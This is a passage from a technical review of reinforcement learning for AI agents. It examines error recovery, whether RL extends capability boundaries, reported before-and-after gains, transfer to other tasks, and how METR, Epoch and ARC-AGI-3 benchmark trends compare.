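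After a mistake the pattern reversed. The researchers created errors by making a random FrozenLake move that led away from the goal, or by having a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. From these positions, the RL model chose the better action in 65.7% of the FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of the DeepCoder-MT cases. It was also more likely to finish the task:

| Environment | Base model succeeds after an error | RL model succeeds after an error |
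|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The RL model also finishes more tasks from a normal start, so the success rates alone don't prove better recovery. The comparison of single actions is more convincing, because the RL model had an advantage after errors but not in the mixed set of situations. Those errors were artificial, but a test on BFCL used 191 tool-call errors that the models made themselves. The RL model fixed 41.4% of them with its next action, and the base model fixed 27.2%.

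The formula for long tasks could not distinguish between an agent becoming more accurate at each step, better at repairing errors or quicker to finish. In these environments, the evidence points to better error repair. The experiments also provide the before-and-after comparison missing from Sinha and colleagues' work on self-conditioning.

Training can improve recovery from errors without making ordinary actions worse. The FrozenLake model improved both in general and after errors when trained with GiGPO, an algorithm that also assigns credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares attempts that pass through the same state, which happens often on a small grid. On DeepCoder-MT, where attempts rarely produce exactly the same program, the RL model again had no consistent advantage in single actions.

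### New trajectories made of familiar actions

The RL model solves tasks that the base model fails 128 times, even though most of its actions are no better than the base model's. To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base model gives to both models' actions on Terminal-Bench. Their averages imply that a typical action by the RL model is about seven times less likely under the base model than one of the base model's own. The two distributions overlap a great deal, so a single action rarely looks strange. But small differences multiply over many turns, as they do in the success rates on 100-step tasks. If the factor of seven applied at each of ten turns, the complete sequence would be roughly 300 million times less likely.

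The paper also finds that complete, successful trajectories from the RL model are much more likely under that model than under the base model. This is limited evidence of new abilities, because text sampled from any changed model is, on average, more likely under that model than under the original, and the difference grows with length. A model that had only learned to phrase its reasoning differently would show the same pattern. The base model may also solve the task by another sequence of actions, so the probability of one exact trajectory is a poor measure of the base model's chance of success.

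The BFCL corrections help explain how new trajectories can arise. If a task involved five tool-call errors and the agent had to fix each one immediately, then at the measured rates the base model would succeed in 0.15% of attempts and the RL model in 1.2%. Over 64 attempts, the base model would have about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once, and the RL model about 54%. The base model can make each correction, but it rarely makes all five in one attempt.

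### When RL can teach recovery

RL can reinforce a correction only if the model sometimes tries it and then succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often this has to happen. They trained tiny models, mostly with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million text games. In one, the player opens a chest with a key, but a good key fails 20% of the time, and on 5% of chests the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After one failure, the chance that the key is useless is 21%, and after two it is 57%. With one try left, switching to the hammer is better once this chance exceeds about 44%, so a good player switches after the second failure.

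The base models copied the cautious players in their training data, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After RL, these figures were 10% and 77%, so the models were less likely to switch too early and more likely to switch when switching helped.

RL usually failed when the training games rarely showed the switch. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules (different pairings of obstacle and tool), 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 were in between. One successful run never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because RL had taught a general habit of changing tools after repeated failure.

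The best predictor of whether a run learned the habit was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won. With 10 such groups, one run in ten learned it, compared with half of the runs at about 35 groups and nine in ten at 80. More winning switches within the same group added little. When the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned the habit with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much.

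In the game, the same algorithm either suppressed the rare strategy or turned it into a general habit, depending on how many successes it had to learn from, so the result doesn't fit neatly on either side of the usual dispute. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the boundaries of base models as "largely unbreached" and attributes this partly to sparse rewards. The threshold of 35 successes comes from this small game, and nobody has shown that it applies to real agents. If it did, a correction that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about 3,500 groups of ten attempts.

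Developers can get more successes by choosing easier tasks. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that a compact model gained more from agentic RL on short tasks it could already sometimes solve than on harder or longer ones. *FC-SWE* (2026) directly trains a software agent to recover by having it continue after a failed patch and rewarding the second attempt separately.

### Larger models and longer tasks

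Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks of 5 to 70 turns. Developers also apply agentic RL to much larger models, such as the one described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. That model had trained on agent trajectories before RL, so it did not have to learn the basic format of agentic work from rewards. A small model without that training may gain more from RL simply because it still has to learn the format, so its results may not carry over to larger models.

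In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter software agent with SFT and then RL. The RL stage rewarded correct repairs and tests that distinguished correct repairs from wrong ones. On 270 GitHub issues held out of both training stages, RL raised pass@1 from 35.2% to 43.0% and pass@8 from 51.1% to 60.7%. The pass@8 gain means the agent solved about 26 more issues at least once in eight attempts.

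That is a large gain in coverage, but the base model could also solve many such issues when given different instructions. When the researchers gave it eight different introductions to the task, it solved 61.0% of all 500 issues in the benchmark at least once. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of issues, but they suggest that the base model could already solve some of the problems the agent solved after RL. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the trained agent still solved nothing completely, although it got further on some tasks.

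Failures on long tasks can also be close to success. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 DeepSWE attempts that a base model had failed. Half passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested change, and most didn't break anything that had worked before. If RL turns such an attempt into a success, the all-or-nothing score counts a newly solved task, even though the agent may have fixed only one last detail. After RL, the median number of steps also fell from 150 to 98. So RL doesn't always make an agent depend on longer attempts, although it did in the four smaller environments.

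Some comparisons can't separate the effect of RL from that of the tools. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that an RL-trained model with tools stayed ahead of Qwen3-8B without tools for up to 256 attempts at competition maths, and concluded that tools raise the limit on what a model can do. But Qwen3-8B never had the tools, and with them it might have scored just as high at 256 attempts. Zhai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the base and RL-trained models the same tools and turn limits.

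The remaining weakness of these experiments is the number of attempts. A base model that fails a question 64 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it (at 95% confidence), and 128 failures only lower this limit to 2.3%. Long software tasks take far more resources to repeat. The study of GitHub issues stopped at eight attempts, and after eight failures the limit is still 31%. The evidence about capability boundaries is therefore weakest for long tasks, where new abilities would matter most.

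## Reports from larger agent-training runs: how much RL adds and whether it transfers

Developers who train agents for practical work usually publish one score from before the RL stage and one from after it. They rarely sample one long task hundreds of times, so these scores can't show where the capability boundary is. But the scores cover larger models and much longer tasks than most of the controlled experiments.

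### What a final score combines

Developers often train an agent in three stages. The first is mid-training, which continues pretraining on text made for agents, such as plans, tool calls and long search records. The second is SFT on successful trajectories, and the third is RL. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained with several rounds of SFT, followed by an RL stage intended to break through a "capability plateau".

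A final score combines the effects of all these stages. In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained several search agents, including one that can also read images. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.2% with the same tools. The trained agent scored 30.1% after SFT and 31.2% after RL. RL added about one point, but someone who saw only the first and last scores could credit it with all 31.

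The harness also affects scores. The text-only REDSearcher agent went from 42.1% to 57.4% on BrowseComp when the harness cleared old tool calls each time the context filled up, so that the search could continue. That 15.3-point gain is more than five times the 2.7 points that RL had added.

Comparing different agents doesn't isolate the effect of RL either. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists software agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. Two of the agents start from the same model, Qwen3-32B, and use the same harness. The one trained with RL alone solves 39.4% of the issues, and the one trained with SFT alone solves 52.6%. Their training data differed, so this doesn't show that SFT is the better method, but it does show that an agent can reach the higher score without RL.

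### Small gains after fine-tuning

Several developers report scores from immediately before and after the RL stage:

| Agent (parameters) | Test | Typical length | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDSearcher (30 billion) | BrowseComp | about 100 tool calls | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| KLong (106 billion) | PaperBench | about 730 turns | 55.9 | 62.6 |
| SWE-Master (4 billion) | SWE-bench Verified | tens of turns or more | 27.6 | 33.4 |
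| SWE-Master (32 billion) | SWE-bench Verified | tens of turns or more | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-CUA (397 billion) | Mixed computer tasks | not stated | 73.4 | 77.0 |

The gains range from about three to seven points, but some are less certain than they appear. Chu and colleagues elsewhere report REDSearcher's BrowseComp score after SFT as 40.4, and only that figure is consistent with the average they report for four benchmarks. If it is correct, RL added 1.7 points. The four-benchmark average rose from 47.4 to 51.3 during RL, but most of that gain seems to come from the Chinese version of BrowseComp, which rose from 38.8 to 49.8. The other three scores rose by one to three points. Mid-training had raised the same average by 4.6 points.

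The average number of tool calls per attempt also fell during REDSearcher's RL stage, from 100.6 to 90.1. Chu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to search more efficiently. But if failed searches run longest, the average could have fallen because more searches succeeded, even if successful searches got no shorter. Chu and colleagues attribute a similar fall in the image-reading agent to the strict limit of 20 turns during RL.

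*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports the score of its best checkpoint, which the developers selected using the same validation tasks. The score had fallen to 76.2 by the end of the run, so a more cautious estimate of the gain is 2.8 points.

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has by far the longest tasks. The researchers trained a model to reproduce machine-learning papers, which means reading the paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A second model grades the code against a detailed rubric. After general supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate thousands of trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The trajectories were too long for the model's context, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the paper being reproduced at the start of each piece.

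This imitation stage raised the score on PaperBench, a test with 20 papers, from 38.6 to 55.9. The average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. RL then added 6.7 points. So KLong learned to keep working for hundreds of turns mainly by copying a stronger agent. Its headline result is that it beats Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that scored 51.3, and it already did so before RL.

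### Large gains without fine-tuning

RL looks far more powerful when nothing comes before it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, skipped SFT and applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five environments. In a second version, they raised the limit on turns in stages during training:

| Environment | Base model | RL | RL with a rising turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
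| Question answering with search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

(The paper's text gives 16 instead of 22 for WebArena after ordinary RL.)

The base model often made basic mistakes, such as writing invalid commands, walking in circles, or repeatedly clicking a dead link. SFT on good trajectories reduces these mistakes, which leaves RL less to fix. Whichever stage comes first therefore gets the easy gains, and neither set of figures measures what only RL can teach. Measuring that would require training the same model four ways, with SFT alone, RL alone, both, and SFT followed by more SFT in place of RL. None of these reports makes that full comparison.

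Xi and colleagues also gave the base and RL-trained models 64 attempts at each task, a test rarely run on agents of this kind. The trained model stayed ahead, by 5.5% on search and 7.05% in SciWorld. If these are percentage points, its lead in SciWorld shrinks from around 50 points with one attempt to seven with 64. Most of the improvement would then come from succeeding in fewer attempts, although the remaining lead could mean that the trained model can also solve some tasks the base model can't.

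*SWE-Master* weakly suggests the same pattern. With one attempt, its larger agent scored 3.6 points higher after RL than the SFT version did. When the harness generated eight candidates and chose among them, the scores were only 0.6 points apart (70.2% and 70.8%). This second comparison is uncertain because the paper's table lists the lower score under the SFT version but marks both results as coming after RL.

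The developers produced all of these figures themselves and chose the benchmarks, harnesses and checkpoints, which is a reason to discount the exact sizes of the gains. There is less reason to doubt that RL after SFT adds only a few points, because developers have an interest in showing larger gains.

### Transfer to unfamiliar environments

If RL teaches general habits, such as checking results or changing a failing approach, its gains should carry over to other environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this by training agents in one environment at a time and testing them in others. Scores in the unfamiliar environments usually rose, even when these required different knowledge and actions. Agents trained on online shopping, household tasks or search improved consistently. Some other combinations of training and test environments made the agent worse, and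 the outcome depended heavily on the test environment.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two properties of training environments that help agents transfer to other domains: observations that contain a lot of information, and tasks that require complex planning. The researchers tested the first by inserting small amounts of irrelevant text into the observations during training. This consistently made agents more robust in other domains, perhaps because they had to learn to pick out what mattered. Developers can therefore improve transfer without adding new tasks.

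KLong offers a test on a larger model. Liu and colleagues trained it on reproducing papers, then compared the versions before and after RL on other work:

- On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 314 of 500 issues after RL and 304 before.
- On Terminal-Bench Hard, it solved 8 of 48 tasks after RL and 7 before.
- On SEC-bench, a set of software security tasks, it solved 23 of 300 after RL and 15 before.
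- On MLE-bench, it did better than the median competitor or won a medal in 6 of 22 machine-learning competitions after RL and 5 before. It gained three of these results and lost two.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of generalisation. All four results improved, which is mildly encouraging, but each improvement is small enough to be chance. Even the largest relative gain, on SEC-bench, would occur by chance in nearly one in five comparisons of two equally good agents. Xi and colleagues are more cautious. They write that their agents perform well in the environments they trained in, and they list adapting to new environments and unfamiliar tools as a future challenge.

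### Transfer to longer tasks

Motwani and colleagues found that RL on short chains of word problems improved accuracy on longer chains. In KLong, Liu and colleagues tried a roughly similar approach on a realistic task, reproducing research papers. A full attempt can take 12 hours, too long to repeat thousands of times, so they stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage of RL, four in the second and six in the third.

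The PaperBench score rose from 55.9 to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, although the agent had been spending almost nine hours on an average test task. So practice on the first part of a task may help a little with the whole. The score then rose to 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage. Liu and colleagues credit the longer limits, which let the agent learn from delayed results. But each stage also added training, and they don't report a run that kept the two-hour limit for the same total amount of training.

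The crafting game in AgentGym-RL has tasks with a depth from 1 to 4, depending on how many layers of ingredients the agent has to make first. RL raised success from 81% to 100% at depth 1, from 41% to 98% at depth 2 and from 0% to 72% at depth 3. The gain grew with task length across these three depths, as expected from the arithmetic of long tasks, so results from depth 1 alone would have understated it.

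At depth 4, ordinary RL still scored zero, while the version with a rising turn limit scored 33%. The paper describes this as unique robustness at maximum complexity, but the percentages imply that the test has only three tasks at that depth, so the agent solved one.

### Transfer to non-agentic benchmarks

In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, RL on search had no net effect on mathematics performance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on about 8,000 software tasks, using ordinary GRPO with a reward for passing the tests. Qwen3-8B was a general model, while Klear-AgentForge-8B was already specialized in agentic coding.

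| Test | General model, before → after RL | Specialist, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (agentic) | 5.0 → 6.2 | 26.6 → 28.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (one-answer coding) | 44.6 → 46.3 | 21.7 → 22.3 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 31.6 → 31.8 | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Finding one fact in a long text | 98.8 → 98.5 | 68.3 → 65.5 |

RL hardly changed the agentic scores or the non-agentic ones, except that the specialist's non-agentic score for finding a fact fell by nearly three points. These runs therefore don't show that RL makes the two kinds of scores diverge.

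The difference between the two columns is much larger. Before this RL began, the specialist was already about five times as successful as the general model on SWE-bench but only half as successful on LiveCodeBench. Agentic and non-agentic scores can therefore diverge because of how a developer specialised the model before RL. Similarly, REDSearcher's mid-training raised the score on Chinese web search by 12 points, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, fell by one. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily attribute such a gap to RL.

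Xu and colleagues improved on ordinary RL by adding a second training objective, called ContextRL. The model is given a software issue, the correct fix and two nearly identical trajectories, and must choose the trajectory that supports the fix. With this addition, the specialist scored 30.2 on SWE-bench and 71.3 on finding a fact, both above its starting scores. Using the same pairs as ordinary training examples helped little or not at all, and in one case SFT on them reduced the agent's success rate to zero.

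This shows that agentic training can help on non-agentic tests if it exercises a skill that both need, in this case using small details in a long context. It is weaker evidence about RL, because the added objective is closer to supervised learning: it directly adjusts the probabilities of two answer letters, with a known correct choice and no sampled attempts.

### Why long tasks often give RL nothing to learn from

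The first obstacle is that the base model rarely succeeds. At its 1.5% success rate in SciWorld, about 89% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success for GRPO to reinforce. If SFT first raises the rate to 40%, about 98% of groups would contain both successes and failures. This is a strong practical reason to run SFT before RL, even if doing so changes how large the gain from RL appears.

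Average success rates can hide tasks on which RL produces no improvement. In SciWorld, the base model scored zero on testing electrical conductivity and on mixing chemicals. After RL, it scored 59% on the conductivity tests but still zero on mixing chemicals. Some larger models scored 20% to 40% on mixing chemicals without this training, so the task was possible. A plausible explanation is that the model occasionally completed a conductivity test during training but never mixed the chemicals successfully.

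The second obstacle is unclear credit. As more actions share the final reward, it gets harder to tell which of them helped. When Xi and colleagues allowed the agent ten turns from the start of search training, it improved quickly and then collapsed into unproductive behaviour. With five turns, training stayed stable but the score levelled off. They attribute the collapse to noisy rewards, unclear credit and useless habits that happened to appear in successful attempts.

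RL can also eliminate the variety in a model's attempts, which it needs in order to learn. Researchers track this variety with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) found that the entropy of Qwen3-4B fell sharply to zero after about 250 updates in the standard SciWorld environment. At that point all attempts at a task are nearly the same, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. A milder fall can be harmless, as with KLong, whose score kept rising during RL while its entropy declined.

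### What curricula and richer feedback change

Raising the turn limit gradually deals with several of these problems at once. Early attempts are short, so fewer actions share each reward, and the agent has already learned some habits that work by the time it gets more turns to explore. In AgentGym-RL, this added two to seven points to ordinary RL. KLong also raises its time limit gradually, and its rubric gives partial credit for unfinished work, so two failed attempts can still earn different rewards.

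Yuan, Jin and Cao changed the environment's feedback instead. For the first 100 updates, the environment sometimes suggested a useful action early in an attempt. For the next 100, it sometimes added information later in the attempt, such as progress on the task. All tests used the standard environment without this help.

Across two small models and three RL algorithms, RL in the standard environment added 13 to 20 points over the base models, and the extra feedback raised the average score by another 2.8 points. The researchers evaluated each model every five updates and reported its peak score, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high. Entropy stayed steady for the full 300 updates of the longer run.

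Training became unstable when attempts in the same group received different hints, presumably because GRPO then treated the benefit of a hint as better behaviour. Agents trained with hints also sometimes did worse on requests that lacked essential information, where they should have asked a question. With one algorithm, the smaller model scored 41% on these requests after standard training and 34% after training with hints. Yuan, Jin and Cao suspect that the hints made the model too inclined to act.

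Hints also can't help if the model still never succeeds with them. When the researchers tried the method on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across simulated everyday apps, both models still earned zero reward on every attempt.

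## Score trends of frontier models: do agentic and non-agentic results come apart?

The companies behind the strongest models rarely publish scores from both before and after RL, so outsiders have to compare finished models. If RL gives agents abilities that short tests miss, agentic scores should have risen faster than other scores since December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The two best-known series show little sign of this. Scores differ more clearly between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgement.

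### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the difficulty is the average time of their successful attempts (a geometric mean). AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about six times each, and a program scores the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve fitted to each agent's results predicts success from the length of the task. It can be written as

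p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes (50%) and 15 minutes (80%) imply that b is about 1. The curve then gives 33% success on two-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, and a longer horizon could reflect either better reliability or new skills.

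The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They come with full instructions and an automatic check, and the people who set the times didn't know the project beforehand. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom penalize mistakes, and that the sample of human testers was small and biased. These objections mostly concern what a horizon of several hours means outside the test, and matter less for whether agentic scores have grown faster than other scores.

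### How Epoch builds its general score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The fitting program estimates all these numbers together from the available scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. Models with ECIs of 140, 150, 160 and 170 should then score about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Equal steps in capability produce very different steps in the score, and scores differ little among models far above the benchmark's difficulty or among models far below it. Epoch therefore needs many benchmarks to follow progress over several years.

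Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. At launch, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The ECI is a general score that includes agentic tests, such as SWE-bench Verified and tests of computer use. If agentic results rose faster than the rest, they would raise the ECI too. Comparing the ECI with METR's time horizon therefore understates any divergence between agentic and non-agentic results.

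### The two series since 2023

The scores in the table come from Epoch. The horizons for the first three models come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | ECI | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about a work week |

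The last horizon is less certain than the others. In November 2026, METR published new results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The work-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

The general score, ECI, predicted the growth in METR's horizon about as well after GPT-5 as before. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about 5.5 times, or 4.4 points per doubling. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the figure is 4.3, taking a work week as 40 hours. If agentic ability had begun to outpace general ability, each doubling would have come with fewer ECI points over time. Single pairs of models are noisy, though. Splitting the first period at o1 gives about 5 points per doubling before it and 3.5 after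 it, which on its own would look like divergence.

Both series also sped up at around the same time. When it released its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Epoch found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months.

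METR's January estimate of the doubling time, 89 days or 2.9 months, is clearly shorter than the ECI rule of five points per doubling predicts. But in March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Faisal gives the newest doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, while the ECI rule predicts about sevenfold. The difference is modest at most, and the ECI rule is rough.

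Measurements at the top of METR's scale are too imprecise to show whether such a small difference is real. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence for an upper limit. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November report added much longer tasks.

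Some developers report faster growth on their own versions of the ECI. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's data. Anthropic's has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which cites a METR investigation. That estimate includes unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) acknowledges that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Faster growth in a general index means that measured capability as a whole is improving faster, but it isn't evidence that agentic scores are rising faster than non-agentic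 ones.

### What a general score misses

Comparing many benchmarks at once gives a more direct test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions), 0.28 for competition mathematics and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others.

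The second component separates agentic tests from several others:

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (simulated office work) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (computer use) | 0.37 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | −0.26 |
| VPCT (predicting where a ball will fall) | −0.28 |
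| VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |

Benchmark divergence would produce this pattern, but the models at each end don't fit an explanation based on RL. The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, led by two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, before reasoning models became common. The lowest scorers include GPT-5 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models trained with RL, and versions of GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. The component seems to reflect which company built the model more than how much RL training it had. Epoch suggests that Anthropic chose to focus on agentic coding and that the gains didn't fully carry over to mathematics.

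The component is only borderline significant. Epoch also had to fill in many missing scores using the most similar models, which may hide real differences between benchmarks.

Correlations between benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks with enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Squaring these values gives a rough measure of shared variation. Model rankings on one benchmark account for about 62% of the variation in rankings on another in the same category, and about 46% if the categories differ.

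The ECI correlates more strongly with individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96, but this is partly because those benchmarks are its inputs. Correlations also look higher when the tested models span many years. METR's horizons in this dataset run from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. The general score is much less reliable for predicting which of two models released in the same month is the better agent.

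Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software. Astra's mathematics score is six points above its software score, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Claude models. Their gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general scores in that subject.

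These differences are real but small, equal to a few months of progress. They also can't show whether software scores overall have risen faster than mathematics scores, because Epoch scales each index to the same level as the general one. If RL had improved every new model's software work twice as much as its mathematics, the scaling would have removed most of that difference.

A statistical model from September 2026 described each AI system by four abilities instead of one. One corresponded to long agentic tasks, and the others to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-ability version did. But only 6% of the possible pairs of AI system and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually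 improve on old ones. The result supports the existence of a separate agentic ability but doesn't show where it comes from.

### ARC-AGI-3 and other interactive tests

A general trend can also miss when a particular ability arrives. ARC-AGI-3, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small, unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's best verified scores for frontier models in 2026 were:

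- 0.5% around the release in March (Claude Opus 4.6)
- 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5)
- 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra)

On the same September day, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers could not use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI had designed the second harness's features for managing context. With that harness, Astra took about half as many actions per level as human solvers, on average. The 37-point gap between Astra's two runs is larger than the gain from July to September.

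On the neutral harness, the rise looks sudden partly because of the scale. Converted into odds, as in the logistic curve, the scores of 0.5%, 30.2% and 62.7% become 1 to 199, about 1 to 2.3, and about 1.7 to 1. The odds doubled roughly every three weeks in both intervals. This is only a rough check because the score measures efficiency rather than probability, but it suggests fast, fairly steady progress that did not show while all the scores were near zero.

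Nobody could have used the ECI to predict when the jump would happen. To place a benchmark on its scale, Epoch needs models whose scores differ, and in March all the ARC-AGI-3 scores were close to zero. Scores on other tests of mathematics or knowledge would not have helped unless someone already knew how they related to ARC-AGI-3 scores. Developers also had several months after the release to train on similar games, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. The jump is therefore good evidence that an interactive ability can improve much faster than the general score, but weak evidence that it can do so without targeted training.

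MirrorCode, which Epoch built with METR, tests much longer work. The model has to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code, and can work for weeks without help. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reports that the best model scored 56%. There are no scores spanning several years, so the test can't show a trend, but it does show that models can make substantial progress on coding projects far beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier suite.

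The same newsletter reports the opposite result for another interactive test, EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. So far, Epoch has seen little evidence that they learn from earlier games. Progress on one task that takes many turns therefore does not guarantee progress on another. Rebuilding a program offers a clear target and frequent checks, while the board game requires the model to work out why a whole game went badly.

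### Benchmarks and real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks for its staff. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from real tasks contradict the benchmark trends. He puts the 80% horizon for these tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

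Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. Someone who already knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, who start without that knowledge. A tenfold difference would cut a 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. We can draw a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale:

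| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

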